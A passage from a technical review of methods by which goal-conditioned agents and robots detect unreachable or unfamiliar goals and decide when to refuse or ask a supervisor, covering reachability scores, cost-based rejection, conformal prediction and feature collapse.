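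The best training mixture depended on the problem. On the sword-and-shield grids, Skipper performed best when half the training targets came from other episodes and none from the generator, which fits the large number of closed-off states in those grids. On the second grid, it performed best when half the targets came from the generator. LEAP failed so often on the full-size sword-and-shield grids that Zhao and colleagues tested it on 8-by-8 grids instead. LEAP is more fragile than Skipper because it follows a single chain of subgoals, so one bad subgoal makes the plan fail. On the second grid, the evaluator reduced the number of impossible subgoals in LEAP's plans and improved LEAP's performance.

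The Dyna test is closest to an ordinary detector because it uses a fixed threshold. If the evaluator gives an imagined next state less than a 5 percent chance of being one step away, Dyna skips the update based on it. The resulting values were more accurate, and the agent did better on its training grids. Zhao and colleagues plot how often the evaluator rejected a state but do not give the miss rate or false alarm rate at this threshold.

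These experiments are good evidence that a learned estimate can filter out a generator's mistakes, but weaker evidence about users' goals. When the evaluator rejects a planner's target, the planner can generate another one or explore at random. Rejecting a user's goal leaves the agent with nothing to do, so false alarms do more harm.

In a small grid, testing whether the agent has arrived is also easy, because two states either match or they don't. For camera images or continuous positions, a designer has to decide how close counts as arriving. Zhao and colleagues built such a test for DreamerV2, an agent that plans in a learned representation of its surroundings. The test compares states by Mahalanobis distance and checks whether the agent predicts similar values and rewards for them. They reported no results because they lacked the computing power. Like the density scores, an arrival test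 of this kind depends on the encoding, so a poor encoder could make the evaluator record arrivals that never happened.

### A theorem on unreachable goals

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, combine reachability with novelty to choose practice goals. Their score is

SUN(g|s) = V(s,g) × 1/n

where n is the number of times the agent has visited g. V(s,g) is the average of γ^D, which counts as zero whenever the agent never arrives. On the slippery floor above, with γ = 0.9, V is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 0.62.

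V reduces the histogram to one number and so loses information. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues prove that the probability of arriving within n steps (here n is a time limit, not a visit count) is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹. For V = 0.62, this bound guarantees only a 51 percent chance of arriving within 20 steps, although the agent actually has a 90 percent chance of arriving within five.

By the theorem on unreachable goals, the SUN score is zero if no policy has any chance of reaching g from s, however rare g is. This is because γ^D is then always zero, which makes V zero. A score based on novelty alone ranks such goals highest, because the agent hardly ever visits them.

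Suppose an agent usually starts in the main part of a building but occasionally in a sealed room. It therefore has a record of the sealed room, although it cannot get there from the main part.

| Goal | Visits | Novelty alone | Exact V | SUN with exact V | SUN if V is 0.2 for the sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attic | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
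| Sealed room | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With an exact V, the agent chooses the attic. If a learned V is 0.2 too high for the sealed room, as in the last column, the agent chooses that room instead, because its rarity magnifies the error. A detector that only applied a threshold to V could not reject the sealed room and accept a reachable goal 160 steps away, because with γ = 0.99 the correct V for that goal is also 0.2.

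The theorem holds only when V is exact and no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. If some policy has a small chance, V is low but not zero, so the agent can still choose that goal. In practice V is learned, and Yang, Mustafin and colleagues found that the agent then rejects unreachable goals imperfectly. In two grid worlds where they knew exactly which squares the agent could reach, the agent chose unreachable goals about one eighth as often with the factor V included as with novelty alone.

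The experiments also tested the neural-network version of AdaGoal, which picks the goal on which its ensemble disagrees most. It kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues attribute this to how many failed attempts it takes for every member of the ensemble to learn that a goal is unreachable. Until then the members disagree, so AdaGoal treats the goal as worth practising. For a detector, the same disagreement would be a reason to refuse the goal, but this signal would disappear once the members agreed that the goal was unreachable.

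SUN also uses V to check a goal after the agent has started moving. In a world without randomness, the value of a goal rises at every step towards it, so a drop in value means that the estimate was wrong or that something has blocked the route. SUN then abandons the goal and picks another. In one grid, the agent can enter a room that it cannot leave, and a version of SUN that kept the same goal for a whole episode pursued goals that had become unreachable. An agent following a user's command could run the same check and stop, but only after it had started moving. The check would miss an error if the estimated value kept rising as the agent approached the wrong door.

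### A goal the evaluator was not trained on

A learned V can fail even on goals that resemble familiar ones. When Yang, Mustafin and colleagues used the same layers to process states and goals, squares that looked alike received similar representations, so the network gave non-zero values to goals that looked near but were unreachable. Using separate layers for states and goals made the values much more accurate. SUN draws its candidate goals from the agent's own records, so the experiments did not test goals the agent had never encountered.

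The door agent never reached a purple door in training. The evaluator's output for a purple command depends on whether purple was ever a training target.

Suppose the generator sometimes proposed a picture of the agent at a purple door. No recorded step would satisfy that goal, so the updates would push its estimated distance towards infinity. The evaluator would then probably reject the goal, even if the agent could reach the door in five steps. The updates have the same effect on goals that have not been reached yet as on goals that cannot be reached.

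If purple was never a training target, no update has corrected the evaluator's distance estimate for it. When the encoder places purple halfway between red and blue, the evaluator will probably give it a distance similar to those for red and blue, even if a wall surrounds the purple door or the agent would walk to a red door instead. If purple instead has its own input slot, the untrained random weights for that slot shift the evaluator's histogram in an unpredictable direction.

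The histogram's shape does not show whether its estimate is a guess. A wide histogram reflects randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty), so a slippery floor can produce a wide histogram even after thousands of practice walks, while an unfamiliar goal can produce a single tall bar at five steps. To detect a lack of data, a designer would need another check, such as measuring disagreement among several evaluators, which can also fail.

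Zhao and colleagues tested their agents on new grids, but the targets consisted of the same squares, sword and shield as in training. Zhao (2025) limits the claim to new situations where the world still behaves as it did in training, in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Zhao also argues there that rejecting bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. This is plausible for targets a planner proposes itself, but the experiments measured impossible targets and task performance, not whether agents pursued an unintended goal.

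The generator helps train the evaluator because it produces all of the planner's targets, and designers can sample it in advance. Since designers cannot sample users' future commands, they could instead write practice commands, including some impossible ones, but the evaluator would then be trained on only those impossible commands that the designers had thought of.

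## Choosing when to refuse

To decide whether the agent should go ahead, the designer has to choose a threshold for its disagreement, novelty or feasibility score. The coloured-door experiment didn't need one because it always rejected four of the six colours. The best threshold depends on how much harm a failure does and how much trouble a question causes.

### The cost rule

Suppose a failed goal does harm H, and asking a supervisor costs c. If the agent would fail with probability p, going ahead costs pH on average. The agent should therefore ask when

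pH > c

With H = 100 and c = 1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 1 percent. This is a case of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed for classifiers in 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form: reject an input when the expected loss from accepting it is at least the loss from rejecting it.

The costs can differ between goals, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the rejection cost depends on the input. Suppose asking a question has a cost of 1, dropping a glass vase 1,000 and dropping a sponge 5. A robot should then ask about the vase if the chance of dropping it is above 0.1 percent, and about the sponge only if that chance is above 20 percent.

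The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, so a classifier should answer when it is more than 80 percent sure, and it doesn't matter whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure. This helps because deep networks estimate probabilities poorly, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* notes.

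The designer still needs many trials to find out which score corresponds to a 1 percent chance of failure. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure.

### A thousand commands

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 commands were bad, and the detector caught 18 of them and raised 49 false alarms. The table compares that detector with a weaker one that raises as many false alarms, with never asking, and with always asking. As above, a failure counts as 100 and a question as 1.

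| Method | Questions | Bad goals attempted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Detector that catches 18 bad goals | 67 | 2 | 267 |
| Detector that catches 6 bad goals | 55 | 14 | 1,455 |

The first detector has by far the lowest combined penalty for failures and questions, although most of its flags are false alarms. The false alarms matter little here because preventing one failure is worth asking 100 questions.

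The second detector does worse than always asking. Of the 945 goals it accepts, 14 (1.5 percent) are bad, which is above the 1 percent threshold, so the agent should ask about those goals too. With 49 false alarms, a detector has to catch at least 11 of the 20 bad goals to do better than always asking.

These totals assume that the supervisor always answers correctly and that the answer prevents the harm. Real supervisors make mistakes, which would raise the total for every method that involves asking. If no supervisor is available and the agent abstains, c is the value the user loses when the agent refuses a goal it would have achieved.

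### Performance against the share of goals refused

A designer who doesn't yet know how bad a failure is compared with a needless refusal can plot the failure rate on accepted goals against the share of goals refused. The agent refuses the goals with the most suspicious scores first. The table gives invented numbers for the better detector at several thresholds.

| Goals refused | Bad goals caught | Failure rate on accepted goals | Cost if harm is 100 | Cost if harm is 3 |
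|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 2,000 | 60 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.8% | 820 | 44 |
| 67 | 18 | 0.2% | 267 | 73 |
| 167 | 19 | 0.1% | 267 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 20 | None accepted | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first 20 refusals prevent 12 failures, but going from 67 to 167 refusals prevents only one additional failure. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns for rejection in quantum measurement. When harm is 100, the extra 100 refusals leave the total loss unchanged, because preventing one failure exactly offsets them. When harm is 3, the best choice is to refuse only 20 goals.

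In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) test agents that can hand control to a simulated expert at any step and take it back later. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty equal to a fraction of the expert's average reward per step, so when the fraction is 1, handing over the whole task earns about zero. They measure the agent's return at several fractions and summarize its performance as the area under the resulting curve. Most of these agents play games or cross grids without a goal input, though some control robots that follow instructions.

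### Thresholds from training scores

Designers often set the threshold at a percentile of the scores of held-out training goals, as with the density models. They do this without considering the harm from failing or the burden of asking.

Danesh and colleagues use percentiles only to generate candidate thresholds. They record scores over 64 training episodes and take every tenth percentile from the 0th to the 100th. They cannot test the candidates on the new tasks, so they simulate facing new tasks by training a weakened agent on fewer tasks, with the original agent as its expert. They keep the threshold that earns the most reward in this simulation.

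Across 19 environments, no method came first in more than three, and asking the expert at random with a tuned probability sometimes beat methods based on confidence or novelty. Choosing the threshold with knowledge of the test conditions usually improved results very little, so the choice of threshold was rarely the main problem. However, in 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the test tasks and the expert did substantially better. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

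### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the percentile threshold so that it gives a guarantee. The designer collects a calibration set of n goals that the agent achieves and did not train on, scores them, and sorts the scores from low to high. To flag at most a share α of good goals, the threshold is the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose there are 20 calibration goals and α is 0.05. Then k is 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. If a new good goal comes from the same source as the other 20, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks highest, which has a probability of 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent.

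An uncorrected 95th percentile would use the 19th score, and the new goal would exceed it with probability 2 in 21, or 9.5 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, describes its error level as approximate because it uses an uncorrected quantile. With fewer than 19 calibration goals, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5 percent error level, because k is larger than n.

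The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the detector would flag 5 percent of both the good goals and the bad ones. In the example of 1,000 commands, it would catch one of the 20 bad goals, and the total cost would be 1,950.

The calibration set determines which error rate has a guarantee. *SAFE* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrate their runtime detectors on a robot's successful runs, which limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, a designer needs examples of failures that are representative of future ones. A limit on misses is not enough by itself, because a detector that flags everything satisfies it.

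### Why unfamiliar goals break the guarantee

The argument about the 21 places requires the new goal to be exchangeable with the calibration goals, meaning that every ordering of the 21 goals is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this requirement. An out-of-support goal violates it because the process that produced the calibration goals has practically no chance of producing that goal.

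If the purple-door command always gets the highest score, the detector flags it every time, even if the agent can reach the door. If its score always falls in the middle, the detector never flags it, even if the agent walks to the red door. Either can happen with a false alarm rate of 5 percent on familiar goals.

Smaller changes in the data can also make prediction intervals less reliable. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections from five measurements, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained it 90.2 percent of the time on ordinary test data. This fell to 82.2 percent when the test set over-represented some of the same wing sections, even though every test case was still within the range of the original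 data.

### Weighted and adaptive versions

Tibshirani and colleagues repaired the wing intervals by weighting each calibration example by how much more common it is in use than in calibration:

w(g) = (probability of g in use) / (probability of g in calibration)

The threshold is then a weighted quantile. With the exact weights, the intervals contained the true value 90.8 percent of the time. The method assumes the designer knows these ratios or can estimate them accurately, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The standard form also assumes the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the method to cases where the new distribution depends on earlier data.

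Weighting does not help with an out-of-support goal, because computing the ratio would require dividing by zero, and the proof explicitly excludes such inputs. Weighting can also fail for goals that were rare in calibration. The method gives the new goal a weight too and, as a precaution, places that weight at infinity. With 99 calibration goals of weight 1 and a new goal of weight 10, the new goal carries 10/109, or 9 percent, of the total. This exceeds the 5 percent allowed for false alarms, so the threshold becomes infinite. The false alarm guarantee then holds only because the detector accepts the goal whatever its score.

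Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold as results come in. If α is the target error rate and αₜ is the level in use at time t, their update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and η is a small constant. With a target of 10 percent and η = 0.005, each error lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the method more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.0005. In forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate, a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept its error rate near the target.

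The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it covers only the long-run average. With these settings, the average error is certain to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 points after 10,000. If 20 of 1,000 commands are bad, a detector could miss all of them and still have an average error rate of 2 percent. The method also needs the true outcome for every prediction. An agent that refuses a goal does not learn whether it would have succeeded, and it learns about a miss only after the harm has occurred.

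A third approach is to calibrate on deliberately altered examples. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, which predicts failure from a robot policy's internal activations. It adds distracting objects to scenes and rewords instructions, runs the policy again, and adds those runs to the training and calibration data. This assumes that the alterations resemble the changes the robot will meet.

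On a real robot arm, the approach improved the detector for both policies tested. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real failures) with recall (the share of failures flagged) and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over nine thresholds, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the first policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for the second. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved detector beat constant flagging only for the second policy. The score of 0.73 implies that about 58 percent of the first policy's runs failed, so flagging every run was often right.

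### KnowNo

In KnowNo, a system from 2023, a language model plans a robot's next action, and conformal prediction determines when the robot asks a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built it for instructions that are ambiguous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
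2. The model gives each option a confidence.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence is above a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from 400 calibration scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. Each scenario's nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. If the conformal quantile of these scores is 0.9, the program keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.1. With confidences of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask.

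The guarantee covers the probability that the program keeps the correct option. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot picks the wrong action only when the program drops the right one. Ren and colleagues set the cutoff so that, with 99 percent probability over the choice of calibration set, the success rate on new scenarios reaches the target. For tasks with several steps, they score each scenario by the lowest confidence given to any of its correct steps.

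Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, one sorting toy food by a person's preferences over several steps and the other handling objects in an office kitchen. The target success rates were 75 and 85 percent. The table compares KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit. Ren and colleagues adjusted that limit so that both methods produced correct plans equally often.

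| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its targets for correct plans with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked often. In the food task, it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials. In the kitchen, it asked about 67 questions per 100 tasks and prevented about 25 planning errors, which is 2.7 questions for each error prevented. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if an error is more than 2.7 times as bad as a question.

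The guarantee holds regardless of the language model's quality, but a weaker model asks for help more often. In a test without the robot, GPT-3.5 planned correctly as often as the original model but asked for help in 86 percent of kitchen scenarios.

Ren and colleagues drew the calibration and test scenarios from the same distribution, so the experiments did not test unfamiliar commands. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The second assumption mattered in the kitchen, where the robot sometimes had a correct plan but failed to complete the task.

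### INSIGHT

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested conformal thresholds under familiar and changed conditions and compared them with a trained classifier. Their robot policy is goal-conditioned because it takes a written instruction along with camera images. It outputs movements as a sequence of codes called tokens, and at each step they measured how uncertain the policy was about each token.

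The conformal method reduces these measurements to one number per step, such as the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. It flags a step when the number passes a threshold meant to miss at most 20 percent of the steps that need help. The classifier is a small neural network that takes the whole sequence of measurements as input and learns from steps that an expert labelled as needing help or not.

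The policy performed four kitchen tasks with a real robot arm. The familiar test used 160 runs, and the shifted test used 469 runs with moved, turned or previously unseen objects. The instructions stayed the same, so the state shifted but the goal did not. The table shows step-by-step results with the conformal threshold applied to entropy. The false alarm rates are estimated from the reported averages.

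| Test | Method | Miss rate | Flags that were right | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Classifier | 22% | 80% | 7% |
| Familiar | Conformal | 18% | 32% | 64% |
| Shifted | Classifier | 57% | 73% | 12% |
| Shifted | Conformal | 25% | 45% | 69% |

The conformal threshold stayed within its 20 percent limit in the familiar test but exceeded it in the shifted one. Karli and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer applies in the shifted test. Even in the familiar test, the threshold kept misses down by flagging most of the good steps. In a version of the test that scored whole runs, it flagged every run.

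The classifier was much more accurate on familiar runs, but under the shift it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. To apply the cost rule, suppose a question costs 1, a missed step costs H, and help always fixes the step. On the familiar runs, the classifier has a lower cost than both always asking and never asking when H is between about 1.3 and 12. On the shifted runs, this is true only when H is between about 1.4 and 3, and above 3 asking at every step has a lower cost. The conformal threshold does not have the lowest cost for any H in either test.

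Karli and colleagues also ran a harder test of the classifiers alone, using 500 simulated runs of different tasks by another copy of the policy, trained on other data. A classifier trained on the 160 familiar runs missed 61 percent of the failed runs. Adding the 469 shifted runs to its training reduced this to 28 percent, although the result varied widely between repetitions. A classifier trained on the simulated runs themselves missed 9 percent. Karli and colleagues conclude that the classifiers transfer well to new conditions. That is a fair description of the classifier trained with the shifted runs, but not of the original, which missed most of the failures.

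## Why a detector can miss an unfamiliar goal

The INSIGHT classifier missed most failures once conditions changed. Changing the threshold helps only if bad goals score higher than good ones, and sometimes they don't. False confidence is a low uncertainty score on a goal the agent will get wrong. Its causes lie in the encoder, the policy, the training procedure and the training data, so a detector that uses a different kind of score may still miss the same failures.

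### Two goals with one embedding

Suppose the goal encoder e turns "go to the door that isn't red" and "go to the red door" into the same embedding z. Then, for any score S that a detector computes from the state s and the embedding,

S(s, e("isn't red")) = S(s, z)
S(s, e("red")) = S(s, z)

The two scores are equal, so the detector cannot flag the misread command at any threshold without also flagging the one the agent handles well.

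A detector can also miss an unfamiliar goal whose embedding is nearly identical to a familiar goal's. Suppose the score changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between embeddings, and the two embeddings are 0.01 apart. The two goals' scores then differ by at most 0.02, which ordinary variation among familiar goals' scores would hide.

The proof covers detectors based on densities, distances, feasibility estimates and ensembles whose members share the encoder, but not a detector that takes the sentence or image itself as input.

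### Why encoders drop features

Training does little to make a network keep information that never affects its loss. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the resulting feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs into the region that familiar inputs occupy. This can occur even when the network performs well on familiar inputs. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) finds the same test accuracy with and without collapse on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes.

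*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network did not need features that separate cats from dogs, and a Mahalanobis detector on its features picked out dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The researchers also tested larger networks by training a linear classifier directly on their features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this unfair advantage, the classifier could not separate the two cleanly on the harder image sets.

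Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for classifiers that learn from a single kind of image, such as X-rays. If training compresses the representation as far as possible without losing accuracy, the representation holds no information about the features that mark an image as an X-ray. Real networks compress less than that, but they argue that detection stays unreliable when only a little of this information survives. Detectors on models trained with medical images mistook 53 percent of handwritten digits for familiar images, at a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 percent of the familiar ones.

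The same could happen to the door agent's commands. If every training command begins with "go to", training doesn't require the encoder to represent those words, so "stay away from the red door" may get the same embedding as "go to the red door".

### An agent that asked for help too late

Trinh and colleagues tested several detectors on an agent like the original CoinRun agent. It had no goal input and learned to head right because the coin was always at the far right in training. They ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places.

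A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, served as the expert in place of a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent's score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the first agent's action for that one step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned nothing.

Five scores came from the agent's action probabilities: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action it drew, the network's raw outputs for those two actions, and the entropy of the whole distribution. Trinh and colleagues set thresholds at percentiles of the scores on training levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

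The agent earned more using any of the five scores than it did by never asking, even when it asked very rarely, and the scores worked about equally well. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

Trinh and colleagues then applied the novelty score Deep SVDD to the game images and, separately, to the agent's internal features. It clearly beat the action scores on internal features but barely beat them on images. Neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. Random asking significantly outperformed all five action scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD on internal features. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because it brought in the expert early, before the agent had passed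 the coin.

They trained two reference policies on the test levels to see how much better a method could do. At each step, a reference policy chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Designers could not normally build such a policy because they don't have the test levels. The table shows how often each policy asked for help.

| Reference policy's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
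|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Two policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. One read the image and asked consistently when the coin appeared in the middle. The other read internal features and tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. This worked without any information about the coin because many of the coins lay on ledges.

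Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. This conclusion fits the other results, but the evidence is indirect because the reference policy may have found ledges easier to learn from. Training a network to predict the coin's position from those features would test the claim more directly.

Deep SVDD's weak result on images has a different cause, because the images do contain the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A detector that reads the raw input avoids the shared-embedding problem, but it still has to give weight to the right differences, and familiar data do not show which ones matter. Li and colleagues found the same problem with image features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points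 on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

### Encoders that keep more

One remedy limits how much a network can squeeze inputs together. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires, for any two inputs x and y,

K_L · distance(x, y) ≤ distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K_U · distance(x, y)

where f is the network and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse. One way to get it is to build each layer as f(x) = x + g(x) and limit g so that it changes by at most c < 1 for each unit of change in x. Then f(x) and f(y) are at least (1 − c) times as far apart as x and y. With c = 0.9, inputs one unit apart stay at least 0.1 apart after one layer.

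*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combines such layers with spectral normalization, which rescales the weights to limit g, and obtains close to ideal uncertainty on a toy dataset. In practice the guarantee often does not hold. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most researchers allow c to exceed 1 because it works better, and layers that shrink an image merge its finest patterns anyway. The constraint also needs a distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this is hard to choose in high dimensions. Two CoinRun images that differ only in the coin are close together pixel by pixel, so the lower bound guarantees only a small distance between their features.

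Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its input from its features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) finds that some features still collapse with this method, and that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce the collapse. Keeping more features can also hurt performance. In one test, a network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits when it was forced to encode colour.

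*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) shows this conflict in a simulated robot that learns from demonstrations. The table's colour changed slightly twice during the demonstrations. A detector that used an ordinary policy's features detected the changes, so not every encoder drops irrelevant details. But that policy failed when the table had a very different colour. Majumdar then trained the features to hide the changes from the detector, and the new policy worked with unfamiliar tables. Hiding the table's colour was harmless because the robot didn't need it, but a door agent needs the door's colour.

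Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest giving the detector its own encoder. Their method first compares an image with the training data using features from a network trained on diverse images, then runs a second detector on the specialized classifier's features. On its own, the first network had an error rate of 0.9 percent on images from another domain but 79.7 percent on new classes within the same domain, again with the opposite error held to 5 percent. For the door agent, a general language encoder might likewise catch "bake a cake" but miss "go to the purple door".

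### A policy that barely reads its goal

Even a perfect embedding is useless if it barely affects the policy's actions. This can happen when the training scenes reveal the goal. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In many robot datasets, the instruction for a scene with a cabinet is nearly always "open the cabinet", so the policy can learn the right action from the image alone.

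To measure how much the instruction mattered, one copy of a model was trained without instructions. The table gives success rates in percent on RoboCasa and LIBERO, which are sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
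| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

On RoboCasa, the instruction added only 3.2 points. In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene goes with a single task, and the model did nearly as well without instructions as with them. In LIBERO Goal, where the same objects go with several tasks, the model without instructions failed almost completely.

The RoboCasa result shows that a robot can do about as well on that test without reading instructions. It does not prove that the model trained with instructions ignores them. The 97.4 percent success rate on LIBERO Goal shows that such a model can use instructions when its training scenes are ambiguous, but it may ignore them in scenes that always came with the same task.

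Lian and colleagues explain the effect with a bound from information theory. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and an image v,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information the action carries about the instruction once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, so the training actions carry no extra information about the instruction. If half the scenes with a cabinet came with "close the cabinet" instead, the right side would be one bit.

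Suppose a user shows the robot a familiar cabinet and says "close the cabinet", and the robot opens it. A density model over commands would accept the command if the robot had closed cabinets in other scenes. Value functions that ignore the goal would agree. A detector that scores the scene and command together might flag the pair if its network uses the command.

A designer can test the policy by changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. If the action probabilities barely change, the instruction has little effect. LangForce uses a related comparison in training, the ratio of the policy's probability of an action with the instruction to its probability without it. Training favours action representations that help predict the instruction beyond what can be predicted from the image alone.

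LangForce raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8 to 52.6 percent, and on simulated tasks unlike its training scenes from 55.2 to 66.5 percent. On a real arm, it still failed to pick up a block of an unseen colour in 21 of 30 trials, against 28 of 30 for the original model. Lian and colleagues say the fundamental solution is to collect more data in scenes that allow several tasks.

### Ensemble members that agree on a wrong answer

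Ensemble members usually share the same data, network design and learning algorithm, so they tend to make the same errors where data are missing. If five CoinRun agents all learn to move right, they will still agree to move right in a level where the coin is behind them.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that good training can remove the disagreement among an ensemble's networks. Suppose a designer trains the networks on many buildings. In half of the buildings, the purple door opens on 90 percent of attempts, and in the other half on 10 percent. Nothing else about a building shows which kind it is. The best prediction for a new building is 50 percent, so every well-trained network predicts 50 percent and the measured uncertainty is zero. If the ensemble reflected the real uncertainty, half of its networks would predict 90 percent and half would predict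 10 percent.

Young ran an abstract version of this with the same probabilities and an ensemble of eight small networks. As training grew 3,000-fold, the ensemble's estimate of the uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

The proof applies to networks that learn from many related problems and converge to the same best prediction. For a linear model with more weights than examples, trained on a single dataset, Young derives a different result:

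ensemble variance = α²‖Px‖²

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, and Px is the part of the input x that lies outside the directions covered by the data. If the true weights vary on a scale τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². If the starting weights are ten times too small, the ensemble's variance is 1 percent of the correct value. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the uncertainty. But in this linear case the error is the same factor for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly. Randomized priors can correct the scale if the designer chooses their strength well.

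Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a simple case. If the predictions of single networks vary independently with variance σ², the averages of groups of M networks have variance σ²/M, so large groups barely disagree with each other. Kirsch then divided 24 image classifiers into groups and used the disagreement between groups to detect unfamiliar images. Detection slowly worsened as the groups grew.

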